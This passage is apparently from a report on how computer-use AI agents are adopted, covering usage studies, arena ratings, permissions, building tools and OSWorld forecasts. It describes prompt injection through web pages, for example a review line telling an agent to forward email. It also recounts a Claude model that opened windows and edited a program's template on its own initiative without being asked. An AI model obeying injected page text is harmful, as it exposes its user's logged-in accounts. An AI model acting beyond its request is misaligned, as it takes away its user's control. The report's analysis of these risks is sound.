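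These numbers come from one unnamed person, and a launch peak always includes people who try a product once out of curiosity. Even so, losing three quarters of the users is a poor result at a time when agents' test scores were rising quickly.

The same person told The Information that people didn't know what to do with a general-purpose browser agent. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* also cites problems with speed, reliability and security, and describes OpenAI's turn to specialized agents with obvious purposes, such as researching purchases. Better models can fix slowness and mistakes, but subscribers would still need to work out which tasks to give an agent.

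Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) found similar confusion in a small independent study, *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*. They watched 31 people try typical advertised tasks on two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. The participants were generally impressed, but they often misunderstood what the agents could do, and the agents judged their own limits poorly.

OpenAI made computer use a main selling point of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Forlini (2026) wrote at the time, in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, that AI computer use was still not a mainstream part of how most people work on a computer. This is a reporter's judgment, not a survey result, but no published usage figure contradicts it.

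### What people ask a browser agent to do

The most detailed usage study, *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), covers Comet, a browser with a built-in agent made by the AI search company Perplexity. The study analyzed hundreds of millions of requests from millions of desktop users between 9 July and 22 October 2025. It counted a request as agentic if the assistant took control of the browser or acted in another program, such as a calendar, through a software connection, so the count includes some work done without using a graphical interface.

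Half of the agentic requests came in the study's last three weeks, after Comet opened to everyone on 2 October. The daily rate in those weeks was about four times the earlier average. Most of that increase probably came from wider access, since two thirds of the users got access on that date.

The first group to get access made nine times as many agentic requests per person as the last group. It also had access for five times as many days, so its daily rate may have been only about twice as high. Early users' enthusiasm is still a reason for caution, because people who joined later were less likely to try the agent at all.

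Personal use made up 55% of the requests, professional use 30% and educational use 16%. These were the ten most common tasks:

| Task | Share of agentic requests |
|---|---|
| Help with course exercises | 9.4% |
| Summarize or analyze research information | 6.7% |
| Create or edit documents and forms | 6.6% |
| Search for products | 6.4% |
| Search for research information | 6.0% |
| Summarize or analyze product information | 5.2% |
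| Manage account settings and profiles | 4.3% |
| Summarize or analyze course materials | 3.7% |
| Navigate courses | 3.3% |
| Search social media posts and messages | 3.3% |

Six of the ten consist of finding or summarizing information. The list includes searching for products but not buying them. People may prefer to make purchases themselves because a wrong purchase loses them money, while a bad summary only wastes a few minutes. They may also search far more often than they buy, with or without an agent.

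Yang and colleagues counted requests and left measuring the agent's success rate to later work. A success rate from such data would be hard to compare with a test score, because users choose tasks they expect the agent to complete and stop requesting the ones it fails. If an agent improves and its users give it harder tasks in response, its measured success rate might not change.

The sample also leaves out business accounts and ends the day before Perplexity began releasing an agent that the company rated 23% better. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the tools available to agents, points out that the published usage research comes mainly from American platforms and contains little about which environments agents can reach.

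### Growth in agents that mostly write code

OpenAI's Codex began as a programming tool and now also handles documents, data and other office work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for OpenAI, found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. The table gives their figures for June, with output measured in tokens across Codex and ChatGPT.

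| Group | Used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of output |
|---|---|---|
| People with individual accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| People with organizational accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

A small minority of users produces much of the output. Users' requests have also become more ambitious. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users sent at least one request estimated to take an experienced person eight hours or more, and by May 2026 25.6% did. An AI classifier estimated those times from the requests, so the figures don't show whether Codex finished the work.

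None of this measures screen control. Johnston and colleagues sorted requests by the result the user wanted, so a spreadsheet that Codex filled in by clicking counts the same as one it produced with a script. Much of the growth also came before Codex could operate a desktop. That feature arrived in April 2026, at first only on Macs, according to Help Net Security's *Codex can now operate between apps. Where are the boundaries?*

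Codex has since grown from 5 million weekly users at the end of May to roughly 8 million by mid-July, with more than a million using it for work outside software, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI executives posted these counts as Codex passed each threshold, and nobody has audited them. The fall in ChatGPT Agent's use, by contrast, became public through an unnamed source, so relying only on company announcements would give too favorable a picture.

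Anthropic's data have the same gap. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field for more than a few percent. The sample also gives extra weight to jobs with many small actions, which include many programming jobs.

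In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The median stayed at about 45 seconds. Because the longest stretches grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more independence than people give them.

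That conclusion is plausible for programming, where a user can run the code and see whether it works. It is much less convincing for long screen workflows, because the best agents still failed most of them under the strict score in early autumn. Users who watch these agents closely may be judging their reliability correctly.

### Tasks that people set themselves

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded what people ask agents to do, as usage records do, and tested whether agents could do it, as fixed tests do with tasks chosen by researchers. Each participant picked Windows or Ubuntu, set up the desktop (for example, by uploading a file or opening a website), and wrote a task. Two anonymous agents then attempted it on identical machines. The participant watched the recordings, marked each attempt correct or incorrect, and chose the better one.

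The researchers, several of them from the group behind OSWorld, kept 2,201 of 3,418 votes, covering 12 agents and 1,058 people. They turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If one agent's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the chance that a participant prefers it is

*P = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)*

leaving ties aside. A lead of 27 points gives a 54% chance, and a lead of 338, the gap between the top and bottom agents, gives about 87%.

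The table lists the arena results for six agents alongside their OSWorld scores, which come from runs on different versions of that test with different step limits.

| Agent | Arena rating | Marked correct in the arena | OSWorld success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 52.0% | 43.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 52.3% | 35.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 49.9% | 42.5% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 1064 | 37.4% | 31.3% |
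| CoACT-1 | 1043 | 41.8% | 60.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 1023 | 35.8% | 22.0% |

Wang and colleagues emphasize "striking ranking reversals" between the arena and fixed tests. The clearest example is CoACT-1, which can write code as well as click. It has by far the best OSWorld score in the table but came fifth in the arena. It did well on technical tasks, but on everyday ones it often used code when clicking would have worked better. However, its rating is based on only 110 votes, and the recordings didn't show errors in its code, so participants could not always see what had gone wrong.

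Without CoACT-1, the arena and OSWorld rankings of the other five agents differ only in that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and UI-TARS-1.5 swap places. The arena ranking differs more from those on web tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked behind both UI-TARS-1.5 and Operator on WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, but ahead of both in the arena.

Wang and colleagues also argue that fixed tests often overestimate agents, but the five agents other than CoACT-1 had success rates 6 to 17 percentage points higher when participants judged them than on OSWorld. The participants' tasks may have been easier, and the researchers removed tasks that didn't suit a screen. People watching a recording can also miss an unsaved file that a checking script would catch. So OSWorld probably didn't overestimate ordinary screen agents by much, if at all, but it did overstate the advantage of adding code.

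Correctness was the best predictor of which agent people preferred. When both agents succeeded, neither the number of steps nor the delay consistently affected preference. Speed may still matter to customers, since 821 of the 1,058 participants were paid to take part and had no deadline of their own.

Asking the user for help mattered more. Agents that asked once or twice won more often than those that never asked or asked repeatedly. The instructions averaged about 17 words and often left out details such as where a file was, so a well-timed question could keep an attempt from failing. The link between asking and winning is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the usability study's finding that agents were poor collaborators.

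The agents are all from 2024 and 2025, so the success rates are badly out of date. A new round of testing with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would be the most direct way to find out whether agents that score higher on tests are also more useful on tasks that people choose.

### Accounts from workplaces

Workplaces could in principle provide better evidence, since an employer can count errors and hours. The public accounts rarely do so.

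Taiyo Inoue, a mathematics professor at California State University, estimates that Codex saves four to five hours a week by updating assignments, calendars and announcements in the university's course system, according to Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* (2026). The case is evidence that agents can take over tedious administrative work, but Codex does it by writing scripts, without needing to control the screen.

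The customer stories for GPT-6 Astra are more directly about computer use but include fewer measurements. Silas Alberti of the software company Cognition told OpenAI that the model's computer use improved the company's automated software testing, with clearer videos and reports. OpenAI's own staff used Astra and Codex to edit three hours of footage into a promotional video. OpenAI chose these stories and published them about a week after launch, without giving error rates, hours saved or the number of failed attempts. An employer therefore can't tell from them whether the model saves more time than people spend checking its work.

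OpenAI is the most thoroughly documented workplace, though again the figures cover Codex as a whole. In January 2026, departments such as legal and recruiting hardly used it. By early April it produced about 20% of their AI output, and within another month about 75%. OpenAI was running training sessions and collecting feedback at the time, and its staff have no usage limits. At outside organizations in June, the average legal user produced only 1.9% of their output with Codex.

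Differences between models can't explain a gap this large, because outside customers could use Codex too. Johnston and colleagues attribute such differences to conditions like access to files, management expectations, skills and procedures for reviewing the work. OpenAI's employees also have unusual reasons to use OpenAI's product, so other companies are unlikely to match that month's figures.

### Permissions, prices and availability

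Confirmation prompts are the most visible limit on use. An agent about to send a message or spend money can stop and ask first, which prevents some of the harmful side effects seen in tests but requires someone to be there to answer. If a 40-minute run pauses after 10 minutes while its user is at lunch, the remaining 30 minutes of work must wait until the user returns.

Developers differ in how much they let agents do without the user's approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agent products, reports that ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before sensitive operations, while Comet carried on without asking once a user had started it. The survey found no published safety evaluation specific to Comet's agent. OpenAI warns that extra safety checks on GPT-6 Astra sometimes interrupt legitimate work. In ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before the task resumes, while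 through the API the task stops.

People relax some of these controls as they gain experience. In Claude Code, new users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. They had moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. Watching and stepping in is easier with a log of commands than with a fast-moving screen, so users of screen agents may take longer to make the same change.

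Some obstacles are more mundane. When Codex gained control of Windows programs, it took over the pointer and keyboard, so the user couldn't do anything else in the same session, according to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex’s Computer Use*. The computer also had to stay unlocked when the user walked away, which many offices would forbid. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (February 2026), a study of AI use in online surveys, found that quotas and subscription costs made browser agents less practical than asking a chatbot directly.

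Availability has also varied by region. OpenAI extended Operator to other countries in 2025 but left out most of Europe. MSPowerUser's *ChatGPT's Operator, its new AI agent, is yet to launch in Europe* attributed the omission to regulatory hurdles. In 2026, Codex's computer use again launched without the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. It reached them in June on both macOS and Windows, according to OpenAI's notice *Now in Europe*. A delay of about two months matters little to long-term adoption, but it distorts comparisons between countries made soon after a launch.

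The need for an administrator's approval also slows adoption at large companies. Enterprise access to Astra was off by default at launch, so employees couldn't try it until an administrator enabled it.

### Websites that don't want agents

A website can also block an agent that is capable, affordable and permitted by its user. Site owners have long used a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid. They wrote those rules for crawlers, which collect pages in bulk, not for an agent that visits one page at a customer's request.

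Perplexity argues that its assistant works just like a human assistant, so those rules shouldn't apply when it fetches a page for a user. Some site owners disagree. By the time *The 2025 AI Agent Index* appeared in February 2026, Amazon had threatened legal action because Comet didn't identify itself as an agent. The internet company Cloudflare had separately documented Perplexity disguising its crawlers to get around blocks.

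Both sides have a reasonable case. Customers are allowed to send a human assistant to a shop, so they can fairly ask why software should be treated differently. But the shop has to deal with any mistaken orders, and it has no agreement with the agent's developer about who is responsible for them.

A few website owners could make many agent requests fail by blocking agents. In the Comet study, Google's document tools, email services, LinkedIn, YouTube and Amazon together accounted for 43% of agentic requests. If LinkedIn alone blocked agents, 9% of the requests would fail no matter how good the model was.

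Sites can often recognize agents that don't announce themselves. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Perplexity's agent completed a basic survey in all ten trials, but the page registered its text entry as pasting, which revealed that it was an agent. Survey researchers have reason to block agents because they are paying for people's answers. *FP-Agent* (2026) studies how to identify seven browsing agents more generally. It left out Google's Project Mariner, then in beta, because that agent couldn't complete the study's tasks.

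### Instructions hidden in pages

Web pages can also contain instructions meant for the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent's model receives both the user's request and the page's contents as input, and it may treat text on the page as if the user had written it. If a product review included a line telling the reader to forward their email, a person would ignore it, but an agent might follow it, and the agent may be working in a browser where its user is already logged in to that email.

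Early reports on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, described such weaknesses, according to *Building Browser Agents* (2025). *The 2025 AI Agent Index* treats them as a basic difficulty for any agent that reads pages written by strangers. Higher task scores don't remove the problem, because an agent that gets better at carrying out instructions also gets better at carrying out those it should ignore, unless its developer has trained it to tell the difference.

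Businesses can reduce the danger by limiting where an agent may go. OpenAI lets administrators restrict Astra to approved websites and desktop programs, control uploads and downloads, and widen access over time. A list of approved sites and programs hardly affects a company that wants invoices copied between two known systems. It is much more limiting for someone who wants an agent to search the whole web for a cheaper supplier, because any useful new site the agent finds won't have been approved.

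## Easier building tools and less experienced developers

Someone has to connect an agent's model to a screen, list the sites the agent may use, and decide when it should stop and ask the user. In October 2024 Anthropic expected this work to become much easier for people with little software experience. Model companies have since taken over part of it. An employee who wants help on their own Mac now needs almost no technical skill, but a developer building an agent for other people still has to do a lot of this work.

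### The parts list in 2024 and 2026

As of November 2026, Anthropic's guide to the computer use tool lists the same four requirements for a custom setup as the company's early documentation: an isolated computer, code that carries out the model's actions, a loop connecting the two, and a way for users to start it. But developers can now get more of these parts ready-made. The table compares the 2024 tools with what Anthropic and OpenAI offer developers in late 2026, and with OpenAI's Codex desktop app as of June 2026.

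| Part | Claude, October 2024 | Claude or OpenAI's models through an API | Codex on a Mac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer to work on | Developer sets one up | Developer sets one up or rents one | The user's own |
| Screenshots | Developer's code | Developer's or a partner's code | Built in |
| Coordinate scaling | Developer's code | Developer's or a partner's code | Built in |
| Action loop | Developer writes it or adapts an example | Ready-made | Built in |
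| Errors | Developer handles them | Developer sets limits and closes failed sessions | User can stop the task or take over |
| Permissions | Developer writes the rules | Developer writes the rules | User approves each app |
| Checking the result | Developer or user | Developer or user | User |

The agent loop has changed most. OpenAI supplies it in a software development kit (SDK), a library of ready-made code, and Anthropic has a similar SDK in beta. Hosted machines appeared much earlier. By November 2024, Scrapybara's *Basic setup* showed developers how to connect Claude to an Ubuntu desktop that the company hosted.

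In one of OpenAI's starter examples, the model opens the details on a fictional parcel-pickup page and reports the locker number and code. The script is about 70 lines of Python, and a single library call runs the loop. Much of the remaining code limits the model to taking screenshots and left-clicking one control, and checks at the end that the details are open. The script also looks up the control's position again just before clicking, in case the page has moved.

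A beginner could run this example in a few minutes. To adapt it to a real supplier's website, they would have to rewrite the limits and the final check, which are the parts that need the most judgment.

On 10 September 2026, OpenAI went a step further with a service in which it runs the harness and, if the developer wants, the machine too (*Introducing the Agents API*, 2026). Developers can start an agent with a single request, although the example in the announcement investigates server errors and doesn't use a screen. The service also includes a hosted browser. Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Managed Agents, doesn't yet support computer use.

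A few things have become harder. Anthropic's older tools shrank oversized screenshots automatically, but the current version rejects them, so developers' code must resize them and convert the model's coordinates back. Moving an existing agent to the new version involves nine changes. OpenAI shut down its preview model for computer use on 23 July 2026. Requests using it stopped working, according to Browserless' *OpenAI Computer Use Integration*. A small business that had paid a freelancer to build an agent in 2025 would have needed a programmer again.

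### Screen control inside a general model

Google used to offer screen control through a separate Gemini 2.5 model. On 24 June 2026 it built the ability into Gemini 3.5 Flash (Quiros, 2026, *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*). One model can now search the web, call a company's own software and operate a screen, so a developer no longer has to pass work between two models.

Developers still have to build the harness. In its guide, Google asks them to provide an isolated machine and code that carries out clicks and typing. The model gives positions on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid regardless of screen size, and the developer's code has to convert them to pixels. On a 1440×900 display, for example, a click at (450, 120) has to land at (648, 108). The arithmetic is simple, but a beginner has to know that it is needed.

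Defaults matter more to inexperienced developers than to experts, who know what to change. Anthropic automatically scans screenshots for hidden instructions, and developers have to contact support to turn the scanning off. Gemini has a similar check, but developers have to turn it on. Google also trained the model to resist hidden instructions, but The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* points out that Google published no test results to support its claims.

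### A plugin and two permissions

Codex has the shortest setup. The user installs a plugin and grants two macOS permissions, to record the screen and to control apps. The user then approves each app before Codex uses it, and can choose to allow that app permanently. The user describes the task in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Use your computer with Codex* suggests tasks such as copying interview notes from the Notes app into the recruiting program Ashby.

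Codex can read the accessibility trees of macOS apps as well as screenshots. According to MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature*, this accessibility data makes its computer use feature possible.

This comes closest to what Anthropic predicted, because the user writes no code. But the user is using an agent more than building one. The task runs on the user's own computer, through their accounts. Codex can't operate terminal programs, log in as an administrator or approve security prompts. Someone who wants the same job to run every night for a whole department still needs a machine, a service account and a plan for failures.

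### No-code tools and open-source libraries

No-code business tools are meant for less experienced developers. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, office staff build agents by describing them in plain language and choosing from menus. Microsoft added computer use to it as a preview in 2025, and users can run the agent on a machine that Microsoft hosts. Microsoft has a separate product for programmers, who write the loop of screenshots and actions themselves in languages such as Python or C#.

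Someone building an agent with a no-code tool doesn't have to program it, but still has to specify what it should do. For an agent that processes invoices, that includes what happens when the total doesn't match the order, the supplier is new, or the form is unavailable. Experienced clerks know these cases better than most programmers do, which is the best argument for letting them build the agent. But they may never have had to write such rules down, and an agent that has no rule for a case will often guess.

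Open-source libraries take more skill to install but give the builder more control. A developer using the Python library browser-use writes the goal as a sentence and connects a model. According to the online guide *Browser and Computer Use*, the library then captures the screen, reads the page's structure, carries out the actions and manages the model's memory. Cua offers open-source software for controlling whole desktops, including virtual Macs, and also rents out machines.

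These libraries save a programmer days of work, but they do much less for someone who has never used a command line, because that person gets stuck installing them.

### A model that built its own tools

A model can also write the missing parts itself. The best-documented case comes from Simon Willison, the developer who had listed all the parts that Anthropic's 2024 release left to its users. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (June 2026), Willison described asking Claude Fable 5 about a scrollbar that shouldn't have been in one of his programs. He gave it a screenshot and a one-line request to look in the program's dependencies, then left his desk.

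When he came back, the model was opening browser windows, which he hadn't asked it to do. It had no tool for taking screenshots, so it wrote a script that listed the open windows, found the right one and captured it. It couldn't press keys in the browser either, so to open the faulty dialog it edited the program's page template to make the page simulate the keyboard shortcut 1.2 seconds after loading. It then wrote a small web server to receive measurements from the page.

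A safeguard then switched the session to a Claude Opus model, which kept using the same techniques, found the cause and tested a fix. In 2024 a developer would have had to write all of these tools before the model could start.

One case proves very little about inexperienced developers. Willison is an expert, and he wrote about the session because it was remarkable, so we can't tell from it how often such attempts fail. The model also had the program's source code and permission to run commands. It couldn't have edited the template of a bank's website or a locked accounting package.

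Willison worked out what the model had done by reading its commands and asking for a written report. A beginner who couldn't read the code would have seen browser windows opening by themselves and had no good way to tell a clever test from a dangerous mistake.

### Why easier tools could spread agents

Quick setup matters most for small jobs. Suppose a task takes an employee ten minutes a week. If a programmer needs 40 hours to connect the two programs involved, the connection takes 240 weeks to save as much time as it took to build. An agent that takes two hours to set up would do so in 12 weeks if it always worked. Most offices have many jobs that are too small for a programmer but annoying enough to automate.

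Agents need checking, however. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, *h* the time the job takes by hand, *v* the checking time and *s* the setup time, the number of runs needed to repay the setup is

*n = s / (ph − v)*

With an 80% success rate and four minutes of checking, the agent takes 30 weeks to make up for the two hours spent setting it up. With eight minutes of checking, it never makes up for the setup time, however easy the building tools become. The calculation leaves out the model's fees and the work of cleaning up after mistakes.

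The second advantage is that a screen agent doesn't need a separate integration for every program, which is most valuable for software without an API. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* quotes Davide Locatelli, a research engineer whose agents work in healthcare and insurance systems of this kind. He says that after his agents switched to Anthropic's new tool in August 2026, with the same instructions, the longest claims workflow took 13 minutes instead of 32, costs fell by about 30%, and the agents completed every task. The quotation doesn't include the number of runs or the earlier completion rate, and Anthropic chose it for a product launch.

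Reusable instructions could help more people use agents. Anthropic lets developers package instructions, scripts and document templates as a "skill", which the model loads when it is relevant to a task. An experienced employee could write a skill for filing claims, and colleagues could use it without knowing how it works. Any mistake in the skill could affect all of their work, so a shared skill needs more testing than a personal one.

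### What stays hard

Beginners' most common mistake will probably be testing too little. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 51% chance of passing three trial runs in a row. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 5% of the time, a tester needs about 59 consecutive successful runs. Those runs also have to cover the range of cases the agent will handle in use, so repeating one easy invoice 59 times isn't enough.

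Those tests need a safe place to run. Someone testing an ordering agent can't place 59 real orders, and many business programs have no practice copy. OpenAI provides a booking demo that developers can rehearse on their own computers without paying for a model. But the rehearsal uses scripted choices, so it tests the surrounding code and not the agent's judgment.

Checking the outcome is hard too. In one of the StateAct runs by Yang and colleagues, the agent had to import 14 calendar events. The file in the downloads folder was complete, but the calendar had saved only eight events. An independent checker caught this by inspecting the calendar's stored data. A beginner would more likely look at the file or the agent's final message, and both would suggest that the job was done.

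The builder also has to decide what the agent may do on its own. As of June 2026, OpenAI recommended three levels of user involvement. The user should take over for the last step of a password change. The agent should ask just before it deletes data, sends a message or makes a payment. For logging in to a site or uploading a file, approval in the original request can be enough. A programmer can build these rules into the code, but a beginner might only write them into the agent's instructions, which the model can misread or a malicious web page can try to override.

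Convenience and security easily conflict over passwords. If an agent has to log in, Anthropic tells developers to put the username and password in the agent's instructions, but warns that working behind a login makes prompt injection more dangerous. OpenAI advises keeping credentials out of page text and screenshots. A separate account with limited permissions is safer, but an office worker usually needs the IT department to create it.

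Better tools don't make it easier to decide who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. OpenAI warns Codex users that websites may treat an agent's approved clicks as the user's own. If a clerk builds an agent that six colleagues use and it submits a wrong claim, the company has to answer for it, but it may be unclear whether the clerk, the colleague who started the run or the manager should have caught the error. This is even harder to decide when the clerk leaves and nobody else knows how the agent works.

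### Lessons from robotic process automation

Robotic process automation (RPA), an earlier technology, uses software "robots" that follow a fixed sequence of clicks and entries in existing programs. Its vendors also promised that staff who aren't programmers, called "citizen developers", would automate their own work by recording it or arranging blocks on a screen.

Recording a task proved easier than making the robot reliable. A robot that finds a "Submit" button by its name stops working when an update changes the name, and somebody has to repair it. It also needs instructions for every exception. Companies therefore tended to give specialists the important robots, while citizen developers automated smaller jobs. This comparison is based on how the two technologies work, because there is little good evidence on how many citizen developers' robots stayed in use.

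Computer-use agents fix much of the first problem. They can recognize a renamed or moved button, so an update is less likely to stop them. But when an agent can't find the right button, it may pick a similar one and report success, whereas an RPA robot usually stops with an error. An RPA robot also does the same thing every time, so a test is better evidence of how it will behave later. Citizen developers who use agents may therefore spend less time on repairs and more on checking the agents' work.

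Developers can combine the two approaches, using an ordinary script for the predictable steps and a model for the decisions. OpenAI sells a service called Decisions for cases where the developer already knows every allowed action. A support program might let the model choose only between "billing", "technical" and "review", then carry out the choice itself. Limiting the choices rules out many mistakes, but someone has to write the list and the program around it.

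High-volume automation still looks like work for programmers. For example, centralinc's open-source browser agent is meant for the same kind of work as robotic process automation (RPA), such as insurance back-office tasks and government forms. It is a TypeScript library designed to run inside Temporal, a system for managing long-running jobs, and few office workers could set it up.

### Do open-weight models widen access?

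Open-weight models remove some obstacles that better tools don't. A hospital or law firm can run one on its own computers, so screenshots of confidential records stay in-house. There is no fee per request, so students and hobbyists can experiment without a budget. The model's developer also can't withdraw it as OpenAI withdrew its preview.

Small models are the easiest to run, but they complete the fewest tasks. Shen and colleagues found that Qwen 3.8 27B and the smaller 9B version completed almost none of the tasks in OS-Omni, where the best model averaged 68.5%. The 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes when stored at four bits per parameter, so it fits on a good consumer graphics card. GLM-5.3 completed more than two thirds of the Linux tasks, but it has 753 billion parameters and would need about 380 gigabytes at the same precision, so it requires a server.

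For general computer work, then, small models let more people experiment but do less to help them build useful agents. They are more promising for narrow jobs. The four-billion-parameter model that Zhou and colleagues trained on browser tasks reached a success rate of 72.8%. A company could in principle train a small model for its own three or four programs, but it would need practice environments, automatic checks and someone who can train a model. That takes far more expertise than using an API.

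H Company's *About the Models API* lists a free hosted tier for Holo3.1, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters that the company trained to operate screens. Beginners can use the hosted version without buying hardware. They lose the privacy of running the model themselves, but they could later move it to their own machine.

### Who builds these agents?

There is little data on who builds screen-controlling agents. The large usage studies count requests, tool calls or users, but none reports how many of these agents were built by people who couldn't have programmed one in 2024. OpenAI's figures on Codex also don't separate people who build reusable agents from people who ask for one-off help.

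Vendors' customer stories tend to feature professionals. OpenAI's announcement of the Agents API quotes the chief technology officers of two companies, Ciridae and Long Lake. Long Lake's Rasmus Wissmann says the company can now set up agents "in hours" for businesses ranging from residential services to architecture. This is good evidence that technical teams build faster. Their customers may therefore get agents sooner, even if no inexperienced developer builds one.

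The 2024 expectation has therefore come true for setup. People who can't program can now put an agent to work on their own computer, and programmers have to write less code. It is still unknown whether beginners are building agents that other people can rely on. The most useful figures would be the share of their agents still running after six months and the error rate. A company that hosts a no-code tool could at least measure how many are still running.

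## Published forecasts and how they have fared

Unlike Anthropic in 2024, several other forecasters predicted a specific OSWorld score by a specific date in 2025, and the actual scores are now known. Forecasts about useful work are rarer and mostly not yet due, but we can already compare some of the reasoning behind them with what happened in 2026.

### AI 2027's 65%

On 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In its opening chapter, set in mid-2025, companies advertise computer-using agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up the month's expenses. *AI 2027* predicts in a footnote that these agents will score 65% on OSWorld. For comparison, it lists 38% for OpenAI's Operator, the best score at the time, and 70% for a typical skilled non-expert.

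The forecast implied a gain of more than five points a month. In the comments on *Checking in on AI-2027*, an October 2025 progress review, one of the forecasters explained that they chose the scenario's details largely by judgment. They picked what seemed most likely at each point while keeping the whole story plausible. The scenario was also faster than their median expectation.

Whether the forecast came true depends on the date, the kind of agent and the version of the test. In mid-July 2025, *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) reported a best score of 45.2%, almost 20 points below the forecast, and suggested that the milestones might take twice as long as the scenario allowed. An AI 2027 author replied that "mid-2025" had meant the end of August. That summer the composite system CoACT-1 reached 60.8%, about four points below the forecast. The best single model in XLANG Lab's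 July runs was 21 points below it.

Scores then rose quickly. *Checking in on AI-2027* records about 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September and 70% for Simular's Agent S3 on 3 October. Agent S3 passed 65% about five weeks after the deadline, six months after the forecast instead of five. But its score relied on ten attempts at each task, so a user who ran each task once would have seen a lower success rate.

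The forecast also referred to the original OSWorld, while the autumn scores came from the version repaired in July. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28% on the original and 36% on the repaired test, while Operator fell from 38% to 31%. Because the repair moved these scores in different directions, scores on one version can't be fairly converted to the other. One commenter estimated that the best agent would have scored only about 56% on the original, which would put progress at roughly half the predicted pace. The forecast was too fast, but probably by months rather than years.

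In early 2026, AI Futures Project reviewed its own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated how fast reality was moving compared with each numerical prediction, and the combined pace was about 65% of the scenario's. The review doesn't discuss OSWorld separately, but it describes a similar miss on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, where AI 2027 expected 85% by mid-2025 and the best model scored 74.5%. It also confirms the scenario's prediction that agents like Operator would struggle to attract many users.

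*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%. The authors had already removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the calculation, so the higher figure is not evidence that the OSWorld forecast was accurate.

### A survey and two markets

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast several AI results for the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the 421 participants as mostly junior people with some experience in AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

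When the forecasts were made, the best OSWorld score was 24.5%. The median forecast for the end of the year was 60%, but the best score reached 72.6%. Participants therefore expected a gain of 35.5 points, about a quarter less than the actual gain of 48.1.

Participants who forecast high scores tended to see the remaining obstacles as engineering problems that enough research time would solve. Those who forecast low scores thought the test required visual skills that language models lacked. Epoch AI considers this argument overstated because agents can do much of OSWorld without the graphical interface. The low forecasts may therefore have been too low even if the concern about vision was partly right.

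The survey counted results from any method, including Agent S3, which used ten attempts. Epoch AI first recorded the year's best result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. Sonnet 4.5, a single model without a code channel, had scored 62.9% in October. The 60% forecast was therefore more accurate for an ordinary agent making one attempt than the official error suggests.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus came closer. In June 2025, their median answer to *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025* (2024) was 72.3%, 0.3 points below the result. They had several more months of evidence than most survey participants, but there were only 11 of them, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from 62.9% to 82.3%. The close match was partly luck. Metaculus later showed 71.9%, with a twelfth forecaster included.

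A small Manifold market with the same title let people bet on ranges of scores. It gave the highest odds, 24%, to a result between 80% and 90%, and 21% to the correct range of 70% to 80%. The market's median was about 73%, which was nearly right even though the range it favored was wrong. The odds are undated, and traders may already have known some of the autumn results.

### An extrapolation that reached 80%

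In an online forum discussion in mid-2025, one participant tried to predict the year-end OSWorld score from task length. The best agent at the time scored 45%. The participant ranked 73 example OSWorld tasks by length and found that the one at the 45th percentile took about 27 actions. The method assumed that agents could do every task up to that length and none beyond it.

The participant then assumed that this maximum length would double every three months. Two doublings before the end of the year would raise it from 27 actions to about 100. Roughly 80% of the example tasks were no longer than that, so the participant predicted a score of 80%, but thought this sounded high. Another person in the discussion used human working time instead of actions, assumed a doubling time of about four months, and arrived at a 50% time horizon of eight minutes and a score above 80%.

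The actual result, 72.6%, was about seven points below the extrapolation. The extrapolation correctly predicted a large and rapid gain and came closer than the survey's median, though it covered a period about half a year shorter.

The forecast was wrong about why scores would rise. Epoch AI's review of the full test found that only about 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions and 5% need more than 50. An agent that could complete every task of up to 27 actions would therefore have scored at least 88% in mid-2025, not 45%. Raising that limit to 100 actions could then have added at most 12 points, but the best score rose by almost 28. Most of the gain must have come from short tasks that agents had been failing. The 73 examples were either unusually long or had their actions counted differently.

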